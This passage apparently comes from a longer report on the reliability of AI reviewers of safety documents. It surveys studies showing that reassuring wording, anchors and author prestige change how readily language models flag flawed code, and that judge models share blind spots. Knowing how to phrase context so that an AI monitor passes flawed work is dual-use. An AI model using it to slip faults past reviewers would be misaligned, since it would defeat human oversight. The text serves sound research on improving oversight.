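This is as good as the invented reviewer from earlier who could test premises, but that reviewer sent back only a tenth of the sound documents, while o3 flagged almost half. o3 may also have been responding to a difference in style rather than to fabrication, because GPT-5 wrote all the fabricated papers and none of the real ones came from the same process. When GPT-4.1 looked only for fabrication, its ratio was 76/88, or 0.86, so a paper passing its check provided hardly any reassurance.

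### Which tests measure the problem?

Only carried-through errors measure whether a reviewer can see past a document's consistency. The five main tests differ in how far they include them.

| Test | Known error | Local or carried through? | Evidence that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Conflicting statements and faulty steps | Local | The problem itself |
| Son and colleagues | Mistakes that the papers' authors admitted | Mostly local | The paper itself |
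| Xi and colleagues | A main claim undermined | Partly carried through | Close reasoning about the paper |
| Recchia and colleagues | Arguments for wrong answers, among others | Often carried through | Knowledge of the subject |
| Jiang and colleagues | Experiments that nobody ran | Carried through | Records of the work |

The highest scores for 2026 models come from versions of the second and third tests, in which the text usually contains what a reviewer needs. None of the five tests uses a safety document. An experimenter could create one that does by taking a real specification, changing a figure, and updating every passage that depends on it. Developers might do the same to test their own reviewer.

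Such an experiment would need different scoring. Suppose two clinics use the same specification, which allows the nurse 10 minutes to answer. At night, nurses answer in 5 minutes at the first clinic and 90 minutes at the second. A text-only reviewer receives the same words in both cases, so its verdicts can differ only by chance. Its false-alarm rate at the first clinic will therefore equal its catch rate at the second. The ratio of the two pass rates is then 1, so a pass doesn't change the odds that the specification is correct. The experimenter could still fairly score whether the reviewer asked for a record of night-time answers, and how many less important requests it also made.

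## Does a document's framing steer its reviewer?

A text-only reviewer of the clinic's specification can't determine how long the nurses take at night, but it can raise the question. Whether it does may depend on how the specification presents the matter. By the last page, the reviewer has read the writers' list of hazards, picked up their vocabulary and seen their verdict on each hazard, perhaps before forming its own view.

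### Anchoring, framing and the halo effect

One way this kind of information can sway a judgement is anchoring, the pull of the first figure or verdict that a person meets. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a random number, then asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. People who saw 65 estimated 45%, and people who saw 10 estimated 25%. Similarly, a reviewer who doubts the clinic's figure of 10 minutes might suggest 12 or 15 and never consider 90. The word "controlled" in the hazard table could also be an anchor, because the reviewer reads that verdict before judging the hazard.

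The framing effect is a change in judgement caused by presenting the same facts differently. For example, women who read about the harm of not examining their breasts were far more likely to start examining them regularly than women who read an equivalent positive message. In a review, a table that pairs each hazard with a control may lead the reviewer to check the pairs and forget to look for missing hazards. Vocabulary matters too, as when the clinic calls the nurse's 10 minutes an "allowance", which makes it sound like a time the clinic can choose rather than one it has to measure.

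The halo effect is the tendency to let a good impression of one quality raise one's opinion of unrelated ones. The psychologist Edward Thorndike found that military officers rated physically attractive soldiers as more intelligent and dependable. A respected company's name on the cover or neat diagrams might likewise raise a reviewer's opinion of a safety document.

### Eight models reviewing the same code

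In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether these effects occur when language models look for security flaws in code. They gave eight models short pieces of code and changed only the surrounding sentences, making some reassuring and others alarming. For each effect, they tried two pairs of wordings. The table shows one pair and the average result across both.

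| Effect | Reassuring wording | Alarming wording | Average susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines | Identify potential violations of the guidelines | 33.2% |
| Anchoring | An automated analysis marked the code safe | An automated analysis marked it vulnerable | 23.5% |
| Halo | A principal security engineer, formerly of a famous Google team, wrote the code | A newly hired junior developer wrote it | 18.4% |

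To calculate susceptibility, the researchers started from recall, the share of the flawed pieces of code that a model flags. They took the difference in recall between the alarming and reassuring wordings, ignored its sign, and divided it by the recall with a neutral request. Suppose a model flags 60% of the flawed code when the request is neutral, 50% with the reassuring wording and 70% with the alarming one:

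(70 − 50) / 60 = 33%

A susceptibility of 33% doesn't mean the model's judgment changed for a third of the code. The averages cover all eight models and three programming languages.

Framing had the most consistent effect. Every model, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged more flawed code with the alarming wording. The other framing pair described what was at stake. When the request mentioned that recognising safe code keeps development running smoothly and avoids unnecessary delays, recall on C and C++ code averaged 25 points lower than with neutral wording. A warning that a missed flaw could cause a security breach hardly changed recall. The researchers suggest that models already associate searching for flaws with the danger of a breach, so only the message about delays added a new consideration. A developer who tells an AI reviewer that the release is urgent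 could therefore suppress objections without meaning to.

The other two effects didn't always go in the expected direction. GPT 5.2 found more flaws when told that the senior security engineer had written the code, and fewer when told that an earlier analysis had marked the code vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no halo effect on average, partly because opposite changes nearly cancelled out. It caught 12 flaws only when the junior developer was the supposed author and 15 others only when the senior engineer was. A developer who looked only at the average would have wrongly concluded that the author's name made no difference.

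### Willingness to object

The alarming wordings did not make the models better at telling flawed code from sound code. The C and C++ test contained 435 flawed pieces of code and 435 sound counterparts, so Shahriar and colleagues could also count false alarms. When a change of wording raised or lowered the share of flawed code a model flagged, the share of sound code it flagged moved in the same direction, by about 0.99 percentage points for each point.

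Precision, the share of a model's flags that are right, therefore stayed about the same. Some invented figures show why this matters. Out of 100 flawed and 100 sound pieces of code, a model flags 60 of the flawed and 55 of the sound:

60 / (60 + 55) = 52%

An alarming sentence then leads it to flag 20 more of each:

80 / (80 + 75) = 52%

The model has caught 20 more flaws, but each of its flags is no more likely to be correct. If the sentence had made the model read the code more carefully, the 20 extra flaws should have come with few extra false alarms. With no extra false alarms, the precision would be 80 / (80 + 55), or 59%. Shahriar and colleagues compare the effect to turning a volume knob, because the context changed how readily a model objected but not how well it could tell flawed code from sound code.

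The models' explanations support this interpretation. GPT 5.2 passed nine flawed pieces of code when the request was neutral but flagged them when it read that the senior engineer had written them. It named the actual flaw in only two of the nine, while two more explanations were partly right and five were clearly wrong. One piece of code assumed, without checking, that certain names in a file were unique, so a file with duplicates would crash the program. GPT 5.2 instead reported a dangling pointer, a memory fault that the code did not have.

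o3 behaved similarly in the tests on fabricated research papers. When its only task was to look for fabrication, it caught more of the fake papers but also wrongly flagged far more of the real ones. Changing the request can still help if missed faults do much more harm than false alarms, as they often do in safety work. But a longer list of objections doesn't prove that a review is better.

Precision in the code experiment stayed between 0.49 and 0.55, and a model that flagged code at random would score 0.5. So these models could barely tell the flawed code from its sound counterparts. A more capable reviewer might lose more accuracy from a misleading context, or might be harder to sway.

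It might also be sensible for a reviewer to look harder at code that a good scanner has already marked vulnerable. Shahriar and colleagues reply that looking harder at sound code would not turn up flaws, yet the false alarms rose. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a reviewer who reasonably trusts an accurate scanner will sometimes repeat its false alarms. The framing results are more convincing. A sentence about avoiding delays contains no information about the code, so sensible use of evidence can't explain a 25-point fall in recall. Even when it is reasonable to trust an earlier verdict, a reviewer who repeats it has not given the developer a second opinion.

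Halo and anchoring affected the detection of flaws that a model must reason about, such as a division by zero that happens only in certain circumstances, more than the detection of flaws with a recognisable pattern. The halo wordings changed recall by an average of 17 points for the first kind and 9 for the second. The researchers think a model is less certain about the harder flaws, so a slight influence is enough to change its verdict. A false premise in a safety document rarely has a recognisable pattern, so its reviewer may be at least as easy to influence.

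### Error counts in the request

A request can also contain a numerical anchor. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages from essays, each with three to seven language errors. Some requests said the passage contained a specific number of errors, which was either correct, two too high or two too low.

The high and low numbers in the requests differed by four. For the two GPT and two Claude models, reported error counts changed by 3.28 to 3.74, or 82% to 94% of that difference. The two Gemini models' counts changed by only 0.14 and 0.21, but these models reported two or three errors too few whatever the request said, so Yang does not conclude that they are more resistant to framing.

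Telling the models the true number did little to help them find the errors. In a follow-up with 83 passages, it raised their score for getting the count right by 0.22 but their score for making the right corrections by only 0.04, both on a scale from 0 to 1. One passage had four errors. Given no number, GPT-4o found one of them, "theirselves". When told there were six, it reported "theirselves" again and added five errors that did not exist, including four unwanted spaces before punctuation.

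Yang points out that the models might just have been following instructions, since listing six errors is one way to obey someone who says a text has exactly six. Either way, a developer who writes "the last reviewer found three problems" may get three problems back, and would be wise to leave the number out.

### Questions that name an answer

The wording of a question can presuppose an answer. In *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026), nine open models answered questions about law, medicine and finance. The researchers varied the question but kept the facts the same. In one case, a person wanted to know whom to name in a small claims action against a chain whose local shop had closed. The right label was "courts", but some versions asked whether it was a "consumer" matter.

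In the multiple-choice tests, the models answered between 55% and 62% of the neutral questions correctly. When the question named a wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 27.5% for the smaller Mistral model to 61.0% for the largest Llama model. Within each family, the wrong answer generally affected larger models' accuracy less.

The researchers also tried putting a misleading premise next to a neutral question, and this did far less harm. Accuracy was between 67% and 85%, higher than with no premise, which suggests that some of the premises gave useful hints. The result suggests that a developer should avoid asking "Is the 10-minute allowance adequate?" when "How long will a nurse take to answer?" would do, but it doesn't show that false premises in a safety document are harmless.

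Kim and colleagues tested models with no more than 70 billion parameters and had them answer in a few words without reasoning first. A large developer would probably choose a different kind of model as a reviewer.

### Evidence of resistance

Framing seems to matter less when the model has the relevant evidence. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about each medical treatment both positively ("Does this treatment work?") and negatively ("Does it not work?"). The two answers gave the same conclusion about the trials in 72.0% of cases, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice. Most of the inconsistency was therefore ordinary variation between answers, and framing added about four percentage points.

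The effect grew when a simulated patient kept pressing the same view. Over four-turn conversations the gap was nearly eight points, with agreement falling from 78.4% to 70.7%. A developer who answers an AI reviewer's objections one by one in the same conversation might similarly sway its judgment. Another language model judged whether the answers agreed, so its mistakes may have affected these figures.

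Some newer models also show little anchoring to numbers that are obviously irrelevant. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) showed models a number, told them that an unrelated random-number generator had produced it, and then asked for quantities such as real-world measurements. The high number was 1.5 times the true value and the low number was the true value divided by 1.5, so for a true value of 600 they were 900 and 400.

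An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the numbers did on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.039, so showing it 900 instead of 400 would raise its estimate by only about 3%. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, had an index of about 0.95, so the same change would more than double its estimate.

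These results are encouraging, but Jhang reports them as descriptive and warns that a model may resist an anchor because it already knows the answer. Preliminary checks suggested this was a problem with gpt-6.1-sol. No model could already know the clinic's night-time figure, and a reviewer has some reason to believe the 10 minutes because it comes from the people who run the clinic, not from a random-number generator. In another of the experiments, the models judged which of two options was better for someone. A randomly assigned label often had little effect on their answers, while advice from an independent adviser had a large effect. A model may therefore be right to ignore random numbers but still give too much weight to a confident expert's mistake.

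### From code to safety documents

None of these experiments used a safety document. In the code experiment, the researchers could change a sentence about the code without changing the code. A safety document's framing is harder to separate from its content, because the hazard list, the definitions and the conclusions frame the review and are also part of what the reviewer has to judge. The framing also continues for hundreds of pages, whereas the models in the experiments mostly read a sentence or two of it.

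The effects might be larger for safety cases. Shahriar and colleagues found more influence when flaws took reasoning to detect, and Yun and colleagues found more when the pressure continued. But a long document may also contain details that help a reviewer notice what its summary leaves out. The code reviewers also had to give a verdict with an explanation of at most ten words, and a model with room to reason might be harder to sway. The rates from the code experiment are therefore a poor guide to how often framing would change the verdict on a safety case. The direction of the effects seems more likely to hold for safety cases, at least for the way a developer words the request.

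Some evidence comes from people who read slanted technical documents. Medical researchers use the word "spin" for wording that makes a trial's results look better than they are. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) describes an earlier study that found spin in about 60% of sampled abstracts of trials whose main result was not statistically significant. Another found that spin in abstracts about cancer trials made expert readers more likely to rate the treatment as beneficial, even though they could see the main result and knew enough to discount the wording.

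A developer could measure the effect of framing on its own reviewer with little effort. It could write two versions of a specification with the same facts, one calling each hazard "controlled" and the other listing the hazards without a verdict, and compare the reviewer's objections to each. The test should include some specifications with known false premises and some without, so that it also measures false alarms.

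### The competence shadow

People have a similar problem when a language model writes the first draft. Umair Siddique, an independent researcher, calls it the competence shadow. When safety engineers start from an AI's analysis, its gaps can limit which hazards they think of themselves. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives the example of a robot that looks after elderly people at home. An AI trained on general writing about robots might list mechanical failures and collisions but omit how a person with dementia would react to a warning signal. An engineer who starts from that list may check every collision carefully but not think about dementia either.

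He describes four mechanisms and gives each a number:

1. The AI's categories narrow the range of failures that the engineer considers, leaving 80% of it.
2. The engineer spends most of the time checking what the AI wrote, which leaves 30% for an independent search.
3. When the engineer finds a hazard that the AI didn't list, self-doubt sets in, and only 70% of these findings survive.
4. Managers see how fast the AI works and cut the time for the analysis to 60% of what it was.

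These numbers are Siddique's own estimates, chosen as plausible illustrations. Nobody has measured them in safety engineering. He assumes that the mechanisms multiply:

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.10

He also assumes that an engineer working alone would find 85% of the safety issues and that the AI would find 65%. An engineer who starts from the AI's analysis then finds only a tenth of 85%, or about 8.6%, of the issues that the AI missed. Together they find

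0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68

or 68%, which is 17 points worse than the engineer alone. The second mechanism does the most damage. It rests on the assumption that someone with 30% of the time to search finds 30% as much, which seems harsh, since people often notice the most obvious gaps first.

Siddique then compares four ways of dividing the work. The last column contains predictions from his model, not experimental results.

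| Arrangement | Who does what | Issues found |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The AI writes the analysis and a person reviews it | 68% |
| Independent analysis | Three people and the AI work separately, then a lead analyst combines the results | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | People do the analysis and the AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | A person does the analysis first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

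The ranking is less secure than it looks in the table. The 88% depends on having three human analysts, while the 85% baseline has one. With one analyst, Siddique's formula gives 84%, slightly worse than working without the AI. The formulas for the 88% and the 90% also leave out the cut in time, although he says it still applies. If managers cut the first analysis to 60% of its normal time, as in the serial arrangement, the 90% falls to 67%. The main lesson from the model might then be to protect the engineers' time.

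Siddique also seems to have made an arithmetic slip. He writes that serial dependency does no harm if the AI can find at least 74% of the issues by itself, but his formula gives about 84%.

The general idea is more credible than the numbers. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This is evidence that people can do worse with an AI than without one, though the consultants weren't doing hazard analyses. He also observes that a hazard table engineers thought hard about may look identical to an AI draft they only edited. A reviewer that sees only the text can't tell them apart, so it is worth asking the developer whether engineers or an AI did the first analysis.

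### Analysing the system before reading the document

The remedy that follows from the model is to analyse the system before reading anyone else's analysis of it. A human reviewer would write a list of hazards before opening the AI's. An AI reviewer could do the same. The developer would first give it a plain description of the system and where people will use it, without the hazard table or any safety claims, and ask what could go wrong and what it would need to know. The reviewer would then read the safety document and compare it with its own list. A review team at Google DeepMind has also used an independent first analysis.

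In the clinic example, the model would first learn that patients can write at any hour and that a nurse must answer emergency messages within 15 minutes. It would probably ask how many nurses work at night, because it would not yet have read that an answer takes 10 minutes. When it then found nothing about nights in the specification, it would easily notice the gap and have a specific question for the clinic.

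This takes more work than a single reading. Human reviewers lose much of the time that the AI's draft was supposed to save, and in the independent arrangement someone also has to merge the lists and settle disagreements. The extra computing for an AI reviewer may cost little, but someone has to write the description of the system. If the developer writes it, it may repeat the document's framing, for instance by describing the clinic only during the day. A reviewer who hasn't read the document will also raise hazards that the developer dealt with long ago, and people will have to sort through them.

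An AI that is first given a person's analysis and then looks for gaps may also follow that person's way of dividing up the problem. Siddique calls this reverse anchoring and guesses that it makes the AI miss 30% of what it would otherwise find. An AI reviewer that starts with the developer's safety document faces the same risk. The developer can avoid some of this with little effort by removing authors' names and earlier verdicts before the review and wording the request neutrally, but the hazard list has to stay in because the reviewer's job is to check it.

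Separate analyses can still share a mistake. In Siddique's independent arrangement, the people and the AI both miss 12% of issues, nearly all because they share blind spots.

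## Do several agreeing passages or reviewers add evidence?

A developer will naturally feel surer when three chapters of a safety document give the same figure, or three reviewers pass the document, than when only one does. How much surer the developer should be depends on why the chapters or reviewers agree.

### Lewis's witnesses

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis explained why agreement can be good evidence, using the example of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A witness who is lying or mistaken could tell any of many false stories, so several such witnesses are very unlikely to tell the same one by chance. If they haven't influenced one another, the best explanation of the match is that the story is true.

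Bayes' rule shows how fast the evidence can grow. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 1, and a witness's report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The report multiplies the odds by 4:

1 × 4 = 4, and 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%

Three independent reports of this quality do much more:

1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and 64 / (64 + 1) = 98.5%

Now suppose the other two witnesses just copied the first. They would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, so their reports multiply the odds by 1:

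1 × 4 × 1 × 1 = 4, and 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%

The chapters that repeat the clinic's 10-minute figure are copies of this kind.

Lewis's argument also requires many false stories to choose from. Two engineers who separately guess how long a nurse takes might both say 10 minutes because it is a round number. If both had said 87 minutes, coincidence would be a much less likely explanation, so their agreement would be better evidence.

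### Witnesses with no credibility of their own

Lewis thought that agreement among witnesses adds evidence only if each witness is at least slightly credible. But BonJour, when he was still defending coherentism, held that enough agreement among independent witnesses would establish their story even if no single report was credible on its own.

In 2002 the philosopher Erik Olsson proved that BonJour was wrong, given the usual definitions. One of his conditions is independence: once we know whether the claim A is true, hearing one witness tells us nothing more about what the other will say. His other condition is that each report, E₁ or E₂, is worthless alone, so P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A). It follows that

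P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A)

A report that leaves the probability unchanged must be equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it multiplies the odds by 1 in the calculation above. Combining any number of such reports still multiplies the odds by 1.

Michael Huemer had published a simpler version of this argument in 1997, but he later rejected both conditions. On his new definition, a report is worthless alone if it leaves the probability unchanged when the other witness does not back it up. He showed that agreement can raise the probability under this definition and a looser one of independence. This result supports less of BonJour's position than it seems to. If a report raises the probability when backed up and makes no difference otherwise, then, because the other witness might agree, hearing it must raise the probability a little even before that witness has spoken, which is close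 to what Lewis asked for.

### More coherence without more truth

Even when sources are independent and each is somewhat reliable, no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two stories is more likely to be true, everything else being equal. Bovens and Hartmann prove this in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, and Olsson proved a similar result in 2005.

To see how this can happen, suppose there are two sets, A and B, of three statements each, and a separate source reports each statement. Before anyone reports, each set has a 10% chance of being entirely true, but the sets are likely to be wrong in different ways.

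| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 10% |
| Exactly two false | 0% | 80% |
| All three false | 60% | 0% |

If the sources are weak, a report is twice as likely when its statement is true as when it is false. Each false statement then halves the chance of hearing all three reports, and the probability that the whole set is true becomes

A: 10 / (10 + 30/2 + 0/4 + 60/8) = 31%

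B: 10 / (10 + 10/2 + 80/4 + 0/8) = 29%

With better sources, whose reports are ten times as likely when true, the order is reversed:

A: 10 / (10 + 30/10 + 0/100 + 60/1,000) = 77%

B: 10 / (10 + 10/10 + 80/100 + 0/1,000) = 85%

A measure of coherence depends only on how probable the statements and their combinations are, so it must rank A and B the same way in both cases. Whichever set it ranks higher is less likely than the other to be true at some level of reliability. Bovens and Hartmann's proof works this way. Olsson's proof uses two witnesses who say exactly the same thing and varies the initial probability of their claim, which Bovens and Hartmann hold fixed.

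Defenders of coherence have several replies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere ran computer simulations in which a more coherent set of statements was usually also more probable, on almost all the established measures of coherence. Coherence can therefore still be a useful guide, even if it sometimes fails. Other philosophers, including Igor Douven, Wouter Meijs and Jonah Schupbach, argue that a fair comparison should hold more things equal. But if we hold enough equal, coherence will track truth by definition.

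Angere's reply seems better, and it suggests that a developer could reasonably use coherence to decide which documents to examine first. But these philosophers were discussing independent sources. If a team writes a specification and then edits the other chapters to match it, the chapters aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the document is true than in any of the cases the philosophers considered.

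### Three reviewers with the same blind spot

Agreement among reviewers works in much the same way. Suppose that three reviewers each miss a false premise 40% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it in

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

of cases. Now suppose that 30% of false premises are invisible to all three, perhaps because the evidence is not in the text. Each reviewer still misses 40% overall, so the other 10 points come from the 70% of premises that they could have caught. The chance of missing one of those is 10/70, or one in seven. If these remaining misses are independent, all three reviewers miss

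0.30 + 0.70 × (1/7)³ = 30.2%

A developer who tested the reviewers one at a time would measure a 40% miss rate whether they were independent or shared a blind spot, and might never learn which was the case. Adding reviewers wouldn't help much if they shared the blind spot. Ten independent reviewers would all miss about 0.01% of false premises, but ten with the shared blind spot would all miss 30.0%.

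### Errors that one model repeats

The simplest way to add a reviewer is to run the same model again. This can help. For example, o3 found many more of the recorded errors in scientific papers over four attempts than in one. But repeated runs help only with errors that the model sometimes catches.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model makes every time. They recorded each model's preferred answer to trivia and science questions, then had the model answer each question 15 more times with some randomness. They called the preferred answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and all 15 other answers matched its meaning.

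In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. A developer who runs a large model several times and gets the same verdict may therefore be seeing a self-consistent error.

Many programs for detecting a model's errors assume that an answer the model repeats is probably correct. One of them measures how much the answers vary in meaning. On science questions answered by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it scored 0.88 at telling inconsistent errors from correct answers (0.5 is chance). It scored only 0.46 for self-consistent errors, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer. The low score follows partly from the definition, since 16 matching answers show no variation whether they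 are right or wrong. But detectors that didn't rely on repetition also did worse on these errors.

A second model helped. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues then trained a classifier on a second model's internal activity while it read the first model's answer. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a classifier that used only that model's own activity scored 0.825. These are the scores after adding a second model:

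| Second model | Family | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same | 0.836 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Different | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same | 0.869 |
| Llama3.1-70B | Different | 0.879 |

A model from a different family was slightly better than one from the same family, but size mattered more. The 9.6% also comes from a single pair of models and leaves out questions that Llama got wrong in some other way or only some of the time.

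### Errors that different models share

Larger comparisons are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the public leaderboard Helm. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

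Comparing the models' agreement with random choice overstates their dependence on each other, because some wrong answers are tempting enough to attract independent readers too. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers allowed for company and, on the larger leaderboard, design. On Helm, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement, while a typical step up in one model's accuracy added about 5. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A developer who buys reviews from two companies therefore can't be certain that the reviews are independent.

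Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models agree more often simply because both are right. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong in

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of cases. The researchers' measure, CAPA, is the agreement beyond this level divided by the most there could be. If the two models agreed on 91% of the questions, CAPA would be

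(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

The measure is 0 for independent models and 1 for perfect agreement. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to each option. More capable models made more similar mistakes by this measure too.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge whether other models' answers were right, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version). If a language model helped to write a safety document, a reviewer similar to that model may find its mistakes convincing because it would have made them itself.

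In 2026 two studies calculated how many independent judges a panel is really worth. The formula, which comes from survey research, is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With no correlation the panel is worth all n judges, and with perfect correlation it is worth one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. The average correlation was 0.391:

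9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the errors may have been defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

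*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested much newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses to each of 400 requests, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so by the formula the three were worth 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In the invented example with a 30% blind spot, the correlation between two reviewers' misses is a similar 0.64, so that example isn't far-fetched.

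Whether correlations are this high depends on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Claude and Gemini were also the most strongly correlated pair on Kohli's panel, at 0.60. Yet *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which measured how far models' responses deviated across 62 tasks, found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while most of the other models' deviations were strongly correlated.

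Translation errors also overlapped less. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. In 132 of the 150 passages with a major error, only one model made such an error, and no passage had major errors from all four. However, these counts cover only translations that differed greatly from the reference versions. They miss errors in translations that stayed closer, so the true overlap may be larger.

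None of these tasks involves reviewing a safety document. To measure how much its own reviewers' errors overlap, a developer would have to give them the same documents with known false premises and count how often they miss the same premises.

### What a new prompt, model or source adds

Rewording a request adds almost no evidence if the question stays the same. Kohli's nine judges counted as 2.17 independent judges with a reworded prompt, 2.15 with the answer options in reverse order, and 2.17 with more randomness. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94, apparently because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that on their main test, judges given different styles of prompt shared as many errors as judges given the same style. Training the same model again from a different random start added the equivalent of only 0.11 independent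 judges.

Asking a different question can add much more. For example, telling models to check the premises of flawed mathematics problems more than doubled the share of mistakes they pointed out. So a developer with money for two runs of one model should use the second for a different task, such as listing every figure that isn't based on a measurement. A new task can help the model notice something it overlooked, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks.

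A different model brings different training, and it may catch an error that the original makes every time. The difficulty is that the models most worth consulting tend to share their errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and much smaller open ones, far below the 0.42 between leading models from different companies. But the small models were right only 66% of the time. In Lewis's terms they were more independent witnesses and less reliable ones. If a judge is equally accurate whichever response is better, its verdict multiplies the odds by

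92 / 8 = 11.5 for an accuracy of 92%

66 / 34 = 1.9 for an accuracy of 66%

A panel of six leading and five small models was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, slightly less often than GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%). On a second set of questions, about the safety of responses, the leading models were less accurate and the mixed panel scored higher, 71.3% to 68.0%.

A majority vote may be the wrong way to use several reviewers anyway. On 319 items where the majority of Hossain and colleagues' ten small judges was wrong, removing one group of judges with correlated errors turned 104 of the verdicts right. The judges who saw the problem had been outvoted. A developer can avoid this by investigating any serious objection, even if only one reviewer raises it. The price is more false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of sound documents, and do so independently, at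 least one will object to

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

of them.

A new source of information can expose errors that another reader of the same text can't. The clinic's false 10-minute figure belongs to the 30% that every text-only reviewer misses, but a log of the nurses' answers could reveal it. The log can also be wrong, for instance if nurses forget to close messages, but the cause would be unrelated to the specification's error. Agreement between the log and the specification would therefore be evidence for the specification.

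People count as separate sources for a claim only if they learned it separately. If the shift manager and the project lead both took the 10-minute figure from the staffing plan, asking both is no better than asking one. A night nurse who has timed how long she takes to answer would be a separate source. A reviewer who hears that several people have confirmed a figure should ask how each of them knows it.

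## What changes when the reviewer sees facts from outside the document?

A log of the nurses' night-time answers would show that the clinic's premise is false, but only if the reviewer gets the log and uses it. Researchers have measured how much such material helps a judge, which is a language model that grades other models' work. It usually helps a lot, but the wrong material can make a judge less accurate, and some judges ignore the right material.

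### A careful answer that was wrong

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from RAGTruth, a collection of AI assistants' answers in which people have marked the errors. Someone asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant found three relevant passages and answered that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge read this answer three times without the passages and never found anything wrong. When the same judge also had the passages, it flagged the answer because one passage gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot, with higher estimates of $400 to $500.

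General knowledge can sometimes fill such a gap, but it didn't help here. The judge needed to know whether the three passages mentioned a price, and it couldn't work that out from anything it knew about what builders charge.

Kumar and colleagues state the difficulty formally, borrowing from work by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby on how machines keep a system under control. Let w stand for the material that an answer has to respect, y for the answer, and a(y, w) for whether the answer is acceptable given that material. Let h(w) be whatever the judge has to go on about the material. The judge can be right every time only if

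h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every y

A judge can always be right only if any two sets of passages that look the same to it call for the same verdict on any answer. A judge that can't see the passages can't tell whether they include a price. The answer "the cost can't be determined" is right only when the price is missing, so the judge must sometimes be mistaken. The two clinics with identical specifications but different nurses pose the same problem, and a more intelligent judge would be no better able to solve it.

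### Three judges with and without the source

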